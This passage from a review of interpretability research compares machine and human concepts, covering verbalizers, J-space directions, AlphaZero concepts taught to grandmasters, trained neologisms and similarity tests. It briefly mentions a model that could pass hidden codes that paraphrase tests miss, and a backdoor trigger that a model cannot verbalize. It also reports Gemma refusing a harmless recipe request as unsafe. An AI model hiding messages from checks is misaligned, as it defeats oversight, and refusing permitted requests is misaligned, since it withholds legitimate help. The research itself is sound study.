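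Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on the exact wording. But these tests would miss a system that consistently calls recipes "dogs", because a French translation would still say that the text is about dogs. The ordinary descriptions also contain many false claims about the text, although their general themes are more reliable than their details. For instance, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention.

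The missing 20% to 40% of the variance is also a poor measure of what words can't express. The score was still rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so longer training would probably recover more. The verbalizer also has limited space and may be unable to describe something that people would find simple. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The model might be unable to put the trigger into words, even though other interpretability methods can detect it.

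### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured something narrower, the part of an activation that makes a model ready to say particular words. They calculated how a small change in a layer's activation h would affect the model's final activations at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

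J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Combining J with the matrix that converts final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. Averaging over many prompts separates this general effect from effects specific to one context. The "J-space" is the set of activations that can be formed by adding a small number of these directions with positive weights.

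In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the directions that represent what the model is ready to put into words were typically active at once in the middle layers. They never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could explain. By this measure, at least 90% of what the model represents lies outside these directions.

To find out how much this small part matters, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into a component inside the J-space and the remainder. In one experiment, the model thought of something in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In another, it answered questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The researchers then swapped one concept for another, using either the whole J-space directions for the words or one component of the concept's representation.

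| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Answer changed to fit the new intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| J-space directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming experiment, the J-space component contained only 6% to 7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation, but it had far more effect than the rest. The weak form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture might require deciding whether people understand "most" of a model. The share of variance explained is a poor way to decide this, because the size of an unexplained part may not reflect how much it matters for a given task.

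The remainder matters for other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared among the words it was ready to say. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in the J-space didn't change where it broke the lines. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and the same replacement changed its answer to "65".

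While breaking lines, the model used a feature that it was not ready to verbalize, but that feature was a character count, which people easily understand. The sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space were also mostly about syntax and other routine bookkeeping, much of which is familiar to linguists and programmers. The method can also miss concepts whose names take more than one token, so a feature may fall outside the J-space only because its name is too long.

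People's brains also use information that people can't report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of circuits that adjust a reader's posture. Readers can't say what these circuits are doing, but a physiologist can study them from outside and explain what they do. Researchers can likewise discover what a model's feature represents even if the model can't report it.

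Conversely, a model might generate a description of a concept that people still can't understand, such as a rule with a thousand conditions.

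## Teaching machine concepts to people and new words to models

The most direct way to test whether a machine concept is alien, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, is to try to teach it to someone. Researchers have tried this with four of the world's best chess players. Others have added new words to a language model's vocabulary, hoping to communicate concepts from people to the model and from the model to people.

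### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that readouts of its activations could still accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues describe the deeper representations as "alien", but a low score shows only that a human concept is harder to read there, not that a non-human one has replaced it.

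Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They could not start from labelled examples, so they started from AlphaZero's choices. The program picks a move by searching a tree of possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play it rated best with a line it rejected, and looked for a direction v in a layer's activations that separates the two:

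minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's activations at step t of the chosen and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising this sum makes most entries zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin. Suppose the margin is 1, the layer has two neurons, and the activations are (3, 1) for the chosen line and (1, 0) for the rejected one. The vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) both separate the lines by exactly 1, and the method selects the first because its sum is smaller.

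Sometimes AlphaZero chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, which reverses the inequality. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branch off a few moves later, which rules out more vectors and makes a polysemantic one less likely. Many vectors can still usually satisfy such a set of inequalities, and the smallest one need not be a direction that the network uses as a unit.

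Each vector must also apply to positions other than the one it came from, so Schut and colleagues searched for others that satisfy the same inequalities, which they called the concept's prototypes. In one prototype, White has a queen and rooks near a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and say that such labels are hard to write without oversimplifying.

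### Which concepts reached the players

Schut and colleagues used two filters to choose concepts worth teaching. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. They took a student network that lacked the concept, trained it on some of the concept's prototypes, and checked whether it improved faster on positions of that kind than when trained on random positions.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more directions. At the network's input, AlphaZero's games spanned fewer, so more varied positions can't explain the difference. A concept passed the filter if its vector contained information found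 in the space spanned by AlphaZero's games but not in the space spanned by human games.

This is a reasonable way to search, but it measures only what appears in grandmasters' games, which may leave out ideas they know. An idea that players understand but rarely get to use, or consider bad, would pass the filter as novel.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's preprint (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that the teachability filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty filter eliminated 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both.

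The study can show that people are able to learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts. It can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers discarded nearly everything that looked hard to teach before any person saw it. Nor does it show that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts are alien, since some of the discarded vectors may have been noise, or may have had prototypes with too little in common. The filter also tested a student network, and a person might be able to learn something that the network could not.

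### Four grandmasters

The four players were top grandmasters who had each won a world championship title in classical chess, blitz or women's chess. The researchers chose them because someone who already knows nearly everything people know about chess is most likely to be able to learn a new concept. In the test, the players first chose moves in some of the prototype positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried more positions.

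After the teaching, the four players were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, though at least one concept was not learned. Schut and colleagues say that the results "suggest" an improvement, which is about as strong a claim as four players can support. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem than the small sample. Schut and colleagues controlled for the effect of random positions when they trained the student network, but they describe no similar control for people. The players may have improved because they got used to the format, or because the later positions happened to be easier. They may also have learned something much more general than any one concept, such as that the natural attacking move is probably wrong in this kind of test. A second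 group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have helped separate these explanations, though few players are strong enough to form one.

The players' comments are some evidence that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, rather than just learning a trick. These plans often combined familiar ideas in ways that conflicted with the principles players are taught. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero built up its own associations. On this account, the players already knew most of the ideas and had to learn when to use them. That is encouraging for teaching, but it makes these concepts poor examples of an ontology that people can't share.

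A chess player's training may also make a new concept harder to learn. Thousands of games have given a grandmaster reasons to prefer an attack on the king to a slow queen retreat, which a beginner doesn't have. So if a player fails to learn a concept, it could be because the concept conflicts with what they already believe, not because it is too complex for people.

### Giving a model a new word

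Schut and colleagues didn't need to name their concepts, because the players could learn them from examples. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose new words, or neologisms, for both human concepts that models lack and machine concepts that people lack.

A language model looks up each token it reads in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the tokens to the rest of the network. The proposed method adds one new entry to this table and trains only that entry. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. The training data consist of prompts x that contain the new word w, each with a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋. Training looks for the embedding E_w that minimises the average loss:

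min over E_w of E[L(x, y₊, y₋)]

The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on a version of Google's Gemma with three words:

- A length word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". The original model never met the length limits on the test prompts. With the new word, it met them much more often.
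- A diversity word asked for a response unlike the earlier ones. The researchers tested it by having the model guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 guesses 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always says 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance was only about 20%. The new word raised this considerably.
- A quality word stood for Gemma's own idea of a good response. Gemma scored several of its responses to each prompt, and the researchers used the best as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one.

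Only the quality word is meant to carry a concept from the machine to people. When asked for responses that were "extremely good" in this new sense, Gemma gave answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones. The second phrase was new to the model, because training never included a negation. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, the model refused on the grounds that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes, and refusals were often the responses it scored lowest.

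But Gemma tends to give almost anything 4 out of 5, so the gap may come mostly from making answers worse. Nobody tested whether people could learn what the word means. The researchers noticed that a "good" tiramisu recipe was effusive and used rich language. That observation begins to translate the word, but it comes from reading one example.

### Asking the model what the word means

A user who has a new word for a machine concept still needs to find out what it means. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model. They trained words for seven concepts, such as flattery, refusals and wrong answers, in Gemma-3-4B-IT. Then they either asked the model for synonyms or gave it 12 questions about the word and had a stronger model condense the answers into an instruction.

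A model can easily make up a definition, so they tested each definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. In the table, 0% means the model behaved as usual and 100% means it matched the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
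| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions work surprisingly well, given that the model never saw a description of any of the words during training. But a high score doesn't mean that a description is right, because the test measures one effect of a word, and two concepts can share that effect. The training examples for "wrong answer" were factually wrong or badly flawed answers, while the description is of things like a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters. Gibberish is certainly not a correct answer, so it scores higher than the training examples did, but it is a different concept.

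The stronger model may also have contributed to the descriptions. Many of the questionnaire prompts also asked for an answer of the new kind, so the stronger model could have worked from examples of the behaviour as well as Gemma's account of it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", a word Gemma used often in its replies.

When prompted for synonyms of the single-sentence word, Gemma described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in its list. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average. The same request cut the median response of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has the intended effect on models.

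This would be an example of a concept that models share and people don't, but the evidence that people don't share it is the researchers' own intuition. A person asked to "give me a lack answer" might well write something short. At least some of the other synonyms probably reflect the word that the new embedding started from rather than what it learned in training. The embedding for the short-text word started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Asking for "an accurate answer" closes 27% of the gap without any training. For four other concepts, the starting word was "single", and the synonyms included "solitary", "unique", "unit" and "tiny".

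The seven concepts were also human ones, since the researchers created the examples with instructions such as "be as concise as possible". A harder test used a new word for responses that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference response is. No person could easily say what makes a response qualify. Gemma produced qualifying responses 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, and 28% of the time when shown five examples instead.

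Brevity may explain much of what looks like a machine concept passing from one model to another. When the researchers used the new word for "short" to ask for a short response, 72% of the responses qualified as more probable, a higher share than when they asked for probable responses. When they asked for a response that was both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short and only 24% qualified as more probable.

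### Whether people and models need new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue against the objection that this work is unnecessary because larger models may come to share our concepts anyway. The objection is based on recent progress, since models that could barely write a paragraph a few years ago now write good poems and code. They reply that models have become more like people while catching up with human abilities, and will become less like people as they surpass those abilities. They also expect some inputs to keep fooling models for no reason people can see.

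The reply shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not that the gap will widen. Schut and colleagues point out that a machine can outperform people by having more computing power, by reasoning in new ways with what people already know, or by having knowledge that people lack. A calculator, for example, is better than people at long division because of its computing power, and has no new concepts to teach them. Researchers would need to measure whether larger models' categories move towards or away from human ones.

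A more serious objection is that existing words are enough if we use enough of them, since we often extend our knowledge by combining ideas we already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about a houseboat or a courthouse. They also think familiar words mislead, while a new word reminds people that the concept is new. If researchers find a neuron that roughly tracks sentiment and call it the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to forget the cases where it differs from what people mean by sentiment.

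The follow-up experiments considerably support the objectors. On average, a paragraph of ordinary English did almost as well as a specially trained embedding. Gemma learned poorly from ten examples in a prompt, closing 46% of the gap across five concepts, but Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96% with the same examples. A trained embedding may be much less necessary for a stronger model. However, these concepts already had simple English descriptions, so the results don't show that English would suffice for a concept that has none.

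The argument from combining words is also weaker than it sounds, because new words can be combined, but not yet as easily as ordinary words like "house" and "boat". When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained each word in one kind of sentence and then asked for two at once, the score fell from 101% for the original request to 52%. Training on more varied sentences raised it to 76%.

In the chess study, the grandmasters seem to have learned something from examples without a new word or an adequate description. This is a counterexample to both sides' assumption that concepts have to be taught through language. A word would still help the grandmasters discuss what they learned.

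### Referring to a concept, using it and understanding it

People can ask for ibuprofen by name and know to take it for a headache without knowing how it works. Naming something, knowing when to use it, and understanding how it works are different abilities, and having one doesn't guarantee having the next. The experiments on machine concepts mostly test naming and use.

A new word lets a person refer to a concept. With the quality word, anyone can ask Gemma for responses that Gemma would rate highly, even if they couldn't identify such responses themselves. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. They would count a new word as a success if it lets people communicate something useful, such as a request that the model then carries out, so only the model has to be able to use the concept.

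The grandmasters did have to use the concepts themselves, in positions where they had not been shown the answers. This is much better evidence of learning, although agreeing with AlphaZero in selected positions doesn't show that they play stronger chess. They may also have learned a concept that only partly overlaps with AlphaZero's, one that recommends the same move in most of the test positions but different moves in other positions.

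Understanding the plan would mean knowing why it works and when it stops working. The players' comments are the only evidence on this, but strong players are good at finding reasons for a move once they know that AlphaZero chose it. A better test would ask them to predict, before seeing the answer, which small changes to a position would make AlphaZero choose a different plan. A similar test for Gemma's quality word would ask people to predict which of two responses Gemma will score higher.

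## Comparing model categories with human judgements

Researchers can't run a teaching experiment for every feature of every model. A quicker way to compare a model's categories with people's is to give both the same set and see whether they group the objects similarly.

### Picking the odd one out

The most common test is the odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and pick the one least like the others. Given a dog, a wolf and a dog lead, someone who picks the lead treats the two animals as the most similar pair, while someone who picks the wolf pairs the dog with its lead. People's choices also serve as the targets for similarity losses. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million of these choices from about 12,000 people, using photographs of 1,854 everyday objects from the THINGS collection.

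An image classifier can't answer the question itself, so researchers work out an answer from its activations. They calculate the similarity S of each pair of objects, usually by multiplying the matching entries of their activations and adding up the results. The object outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. Because human answers vary, Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, turn the similarities into probabilities:

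P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

T sets how random the choices are. Suppose T is 1 and the similarity is 2 for the dog and the wolf, 1 for the dog and the lead, and 0 for the wolf and the lead. The model then picks the lead as the odd one out 67% of the time, the wolf 24% and the dog 9%.

This test can detect that a model groups objects differently from people, but it mostly checks broad groups. The objects in THINGS fall into 27 broad categories, such as animals, food and furniture. If these were equal in size, only about one random triplet in 730 would have all three objects from the same category. A network could therefore divide up birds in a very strange way with little effect on its score.

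The test also can't identify the features behind a grouping. Rotating all of a layer's activations together leaves every similarity unchanged, so a network that mixes the discs' size and brightness gives the same choices as one that keeps them separate. The researchers calculate these choices from the similarities, so a good match with human judgements doesn't show that the network itself uses the similarities.

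### The same choice for different reasons

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compares people with VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, to find out what lies behind the choices. It describes each object by a short list of dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", and fits their values to predict the choices. Most values must be zero and none can be negative, which rules out most rotations. The human choices gave 68 dimensions and the network's gave 70.

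The correlation between the human similarities and the network's was 0.55, so one set accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. Some individual dimensions matched better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even these overlapped only partially. One of the network's dimensions looked like "animal", yet had high values for cages and mesh and very low values for some animals.

Standard interpretability methods had not revealed these errors. Heat maps of the important parts of each image and artificial images generated to maximise each dimension both seemed to confirm the labels people had given. Mahner and colleagues found the errors only when they looked for images that scored high on the human dimension and low on the network's, or the reverse.

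Two raters also judged what kind of property each dimension represented. Most human dimensions were about what objects are or what they are for, while many of VGG-16's were about appearance or combined appearance with these properties. Four other networks had the same bias toward appearance. Mahner and colleagues then removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable share of triplets, people and VGG-16 made the same choice based on different dimensions, much as one person might group a lemon with a banana because both are fruit and another because both are yellow.

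This is good evidence that a model and people can make the same choices while using different categories. But the researchers removed dimensions from their fitted description, not from the network, so the experiment doesn't show which features VGG-16 uses when it classifies a photograph.

### Categories and typical members in language models

A simple test of a language model is whether its representations of words cluster into the categories that people use. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments. For more than 40 models, they clustered the items by each model's representations of them and compared the clusters with the human categories. They scored the match by how much information the two groupings share, adjusted so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. The average across models,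 using each model's best layer, was about 0.55.

The models did much worse on typicality, which is how well people think an item represents its category. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues tested whether a model's representation of "robin" was also closer than its representation of "penguin" to its representation of "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. A model can therefore group birds together roughly as people do but organize them quite differently within the group.

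The typicality result is less secure than the boundary result. The figures come from the models' input embeddings, which represent each token before the model has processed any context. The match with human typicality judgements was even weaker in the layers that clustered words best, but a model may not represent typicality as distance to the category's name. Shani and colleagues also couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings they couldn't access.

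They also claim that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, but lose meaning in the process. Their measure of efficiency gives better scores to clusters whose members lie close together in the model's own space. The clustering method they used searches for such clusters, so human categories were likely to score worse from the start.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models with written questions instead of reading their activations. They asked each model 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 objects from THINGS. They then used each model's answers to place the objects in a space and measured how well this space matched one built from human choices.

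The strongest predictor of a good match was instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. This may reflect how well the models answer questions more than how closely their concepts match people's. A model without instruction tuning might ignore the question or its format, and would then look less human even if its concepts were the same. The comparison was also uneven because the people had judged photographs and the models judged words.

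Larger models matched people better (r = 0.45), but parameter count explained nothing more once Studdiford and colleagues accounted for other properties. Two of those properties measured the width of a model's layers, and widening the layers is one of the main ways to make a model larger, so the result doesn't show that making a model larger leaves its concepts unchanged. Greater general ability doesn't guarantee a closer match, however, since several open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 despite scoring much lower on a standard test of reasoning.

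For image models, the training objective may matter. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of one design on two goals, classifying images and modelling what images look like. They tried 11 settings, nine that mixed the goals and two that used only one. On all six of their comparisons with people, some mixture beat both pure goals. That alone is weak evidence, because a mixture would come first on all six about 30% of the time even if the setting made no difference. The stronger evidence is that the best settings were often near an even mixture.

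### When the best match is the wrong model

Researchers often improve a match by fitting a linear map to the model's activations before calculating similarities. Some fitting is reasonable, because people may have the same features as a network but give them different weights. The danger is that most of the match comes from the map rather than from the model's features. A map for a layer with 4,096 neurons, like the one in VGG-16, has almost 17 million adjustable numbers, more than three times the number of human choices in THINGS.

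Avitan and Golan tested this on data generated by a known model. They fitted 20 vision models to the human choices, then used one of them to generate artificial choices as variable as real people's. Then they fitted all 20 models to the artificial data from scratch. If the method works, the model that generated the data should predict it best.

The right model came first less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The errors were also systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly came first on data that other models had generated. Giving every model the same number of adjustable values didn't help. Less flexible maps made the right model easier to identify, but the models then predicted real human choices less well.

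The real situation is harder than the simulation because human choices come from a human mind, which isn't among the candidate models. If a fitted model predicts people well, its activations contain enough information to reproduce their choices, but its own categories may still differ from theirs.

The same problem affects concept-mapping objectives that use similarity judgements as their target. A low loss after fitting may be due more to the map than to the network.

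### People and languages differ too

No model can match everyone's judgements, because people disagree. In one part of the THINGS project, 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. Avitan and Golan predicted each person's choice from the most common choice among the other 29 and were right 67.8% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so a model that is right 60% of the time is about three quarters of the way from guessing to this human ceiling.

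The ceiling set by human agreement varies by task. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a ceiling of 83% for judging which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original. For whether people misidentify the same distorted photographs, the ceiling is about 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So even when people share a category, they often disagree about which difficult images belong in it.

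A ceiling doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose two thirds of people always sort the dog, the wolf and the lead by what kind of thing they are, and one third always sort them by use. The most common answer then predicts 67% of choices, although everyone is perfectly consistent. The figure would be the same if everyone shared one ontology but answered with some noise, sorting by kind two thirds of the time and by use the rest. In the first case there are two human ontologies, and training a model on the majority's answers would impose one group's categories on the other.

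Languages also divide the world differently. Russian has two basic words for what English calls "blue", *goluboy* for lighter shades and *siniy* for darker ones. Pierucci and colleagues also cite research showing that English and Korean divide up the path, manner and cause of a movement differently. English speakers can tell light blue from dark blue, but a concept list in English probably has only one entry for both.

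Researchers who say that a model departs from "the human ontology" need to specify whose concepts they mean. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, so a network with a separate feature for each would match a Russian concept list exactly but appear to split a single concept on an English one.

### Features that many vision models share

Even if people vary, some categories may be common enough that almost any good visual system would learn them. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for such categories in 162 vision models. For each model, they used 50 dimensions to describe the similarities between its representations of 22,248 photographs. They then measured how closely each of the resulting 8,100 dimensions reappeared in the other models. The highest score was 0.54, on a scale where 0 meant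 chance and 1 meant a perfect copy in every model.

People then looked at the photographs with the highest values on a sample of these dimensions. They could find no property common to the photographs for 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped photographs at least partly by the kind of object they showed. Untrained networks had almost no shared dimensions, so the agreement comes from training.

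The shared dimensions also matched human judgements better. Models with more shared dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices better (r = 0.76). When the researchers split each model's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half, the more shared half predicted 42% of human choices and the less shared half 37%. The difference is reliable but small, given that guessing would predict 33% and people agree with the majority about 68% of the time.

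These features may reflect the structure of the visual world, which brains and networks both have to learn, and the shared half also predicted activity in monkeys' visual cortex better. But the features may also reflect human choices. People chose the photographs, which show everyday objects that have names, and most of the networks were trained on tasks that people find useful. Networks trained to navigate by sonar, or tested on photographs of lichen, might share features that nobody finds natural. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models and images are limited in this way.

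Model-specific dimensions were about as important in each model as shared ones. Removing either kind from a description damaged it about equally. Explaining only the shared, easily labelled features would therefore leave out much of what makes a model group images as it does.

### Whether the mismatch will shrink

One optimistic view is that the remaining differences will disappear as models improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this view called the Platonic representation hypothesis. It predicts that as networks grow, their representations become more similar, even when one learns from images and another from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. If human concepts also reflect that reality, models' representations should become more like people's too.

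However, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of the evidence came from measures that rise with model size, whether or not the models have learned anything in common. One cause is layer width. Suppose two layers contain only independent random numbers, and researchers compare them on 1,000 inputs. They use centered kernel alignment, a common similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The score should be zero, but it is about 0.09 if each layer has 100 neurons and about 0.5 if each has 1,000.

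The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of getting a high score by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that one model's representation of a dog might be paired with the other's representation of a teapot. They repeated this many times, redoing the search for the best layers each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffled data usually produced. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs then disappeared. Image and text networks still tended to place the same inputs closest to a given one, but not at similar distances.

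Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs they represent as close together. This would favour agreement on narrow groups, such as spaniels with other spaniels, but it implies much less about how those groups fit together. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is even more cautious, arguing that agreement on local structure doesn't justify claims about a single structure of reality behind it.

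In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), reported that Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, expected very capable models to use increasingly alien abstractions rather than converge with people. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views, and the claim was a forecast rather than a result.

The two views are compatible if models become more like people until they match human ability and less like people afterwards, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also expect. Existing comparisons can hardly test this, because they use dogs, chairs and bananas, which people already understand about as well as anyone needs to. Olah's expectation is about models that understand something better than people do. The comparisons do count against simple convergence, since neither the size nor the accuracy of the 162 vision models predicted how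 many dimensions they shared with other models.

Chess would be a better test case. Researchers could have grandmasters and increasingly strong programs pick the odd one out of three positions. If agreement between the programs and the grandmasters rose until the programs reached grandmaster level and then fell, that would support both views. If it kept rising, Olah's expectation would look doubtful, at least for chess.

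Pierucci and colleagues point out that two separately trained models could converge on a distinction that no human can describe. They argue only that this is possible, and the vision study is evidence against it for everyday photographs, since raters could make sense of almost all the most shared dimensions. The 4% they couldn't explain would be a sensible place to start looking for such distinctions, although a more patient rater or better-chosen photographs might make some of them clear.

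Agreement between models therefore cannot safely replace human labels. An objective that rewarded features for recurring across models would probably favour familiar categories in photographs of household objects. In a field where models outperform people, it could just as easily favour features that nobody understands.

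## Accuracy lost and gained by enforcing human concepts in image models

Since agreement between models can't replace human labels, designers who want a network to use human concepts have to train it to do so. Estimates of how this changes image models' accuracy range from a loss of about 26 percentage points to a small gain. Much of that variation arises because researchers made different comparisons.

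### What to hold fixed

The accuracy lost to a constraint is the accuracy of a network trained without it minus the accuracy of the same network trained with it. Both versions need the same data, computing budget and backbone, which is the large and usually pretrained part that turns an image into activations. Researchers should also test both versions on shifted data, meaning images that differ systematically from the training set, such as sketches when the network learned from photographs. A constraint might lower accuracy by a point on familiar images but raise it by several points on unfamiliar ones.

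Comparisons that ignore these rules can mislead people for years. Imagen, an image generator that can also classify, made mistakes that were more like humans' than those of any earlier model, and researchers suggested that learning to generate images might be the reason. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels. When they did the same for an ordinary classifier, its agreement with human errors rose from 0.28 to 0.35, above Imagen's 0.31. Chang Ortega and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the balance between their networks' two training goals.

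A concept bottleneck trained on 112 attributes of each bird gets more information than a network trained only on species names. A fair test therefore needs a third network that learns to predict the attributes but doesn't have to use them to predict the species. Without it, gains from the extra labels can hide part of the accuracy lost by making the bottleneck predict species from the attributes alone.

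### Closed concept lists

Koh and colleagues came close to a fair test in 2020, because their ordinary network had the same architecture as their bottleneck model but was trained without a concept loss. The table shows their results alongside a comparison from 2026. For the knee X-rays, lower error is better.

| Task and concept list | Bottleneck | Comparison model | Comparison model has |
|---|---|---|---|
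| Knee X-rays, 10 concepts, joint training (Koh and colleagues) | error 0.42 | error 0.44 | no concept loss |
| 200 bird species, 112 concepts, joint training (Koh and colleagues) | 80% | 82.5% | no concept loss |
| 200 bird species, 112 concepts, independent training (Koh and colleagues) | 76% | 82.5% | no concept loss |
| 200 bird species, 22 concepts, independent training (Espinosa Zarlenga) | 47.6% | 73.3% | 500 free units |

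The completeness of the concept list explains most of this pattern. The only large loss of accuracy occurs where the list omits information the task needs, which is also why Parisini and colleagues' bottlenecks lost accuracy on synthetic data. The 112 bird attributes fully determine the species, and the ten clinical concepts cover most of what a radiologist looks at in a knee.

Even a complete list of concepts can reduce accuracy, because the network may make mistakes when it predicts the concepts from the image. These mistakes matter more when the classes are similar. Suppose a network predicts every concept correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. If two equally common species differ in only one listed concept, the network confuses them 5% of the time. If they differ in five, it can go by the majority of the five, and it confuses them about 0.1% of the time. A concept predictor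 that is accurate enough to tell birds from planes may therefore be too inaccurate to tell similar sparrows apart.

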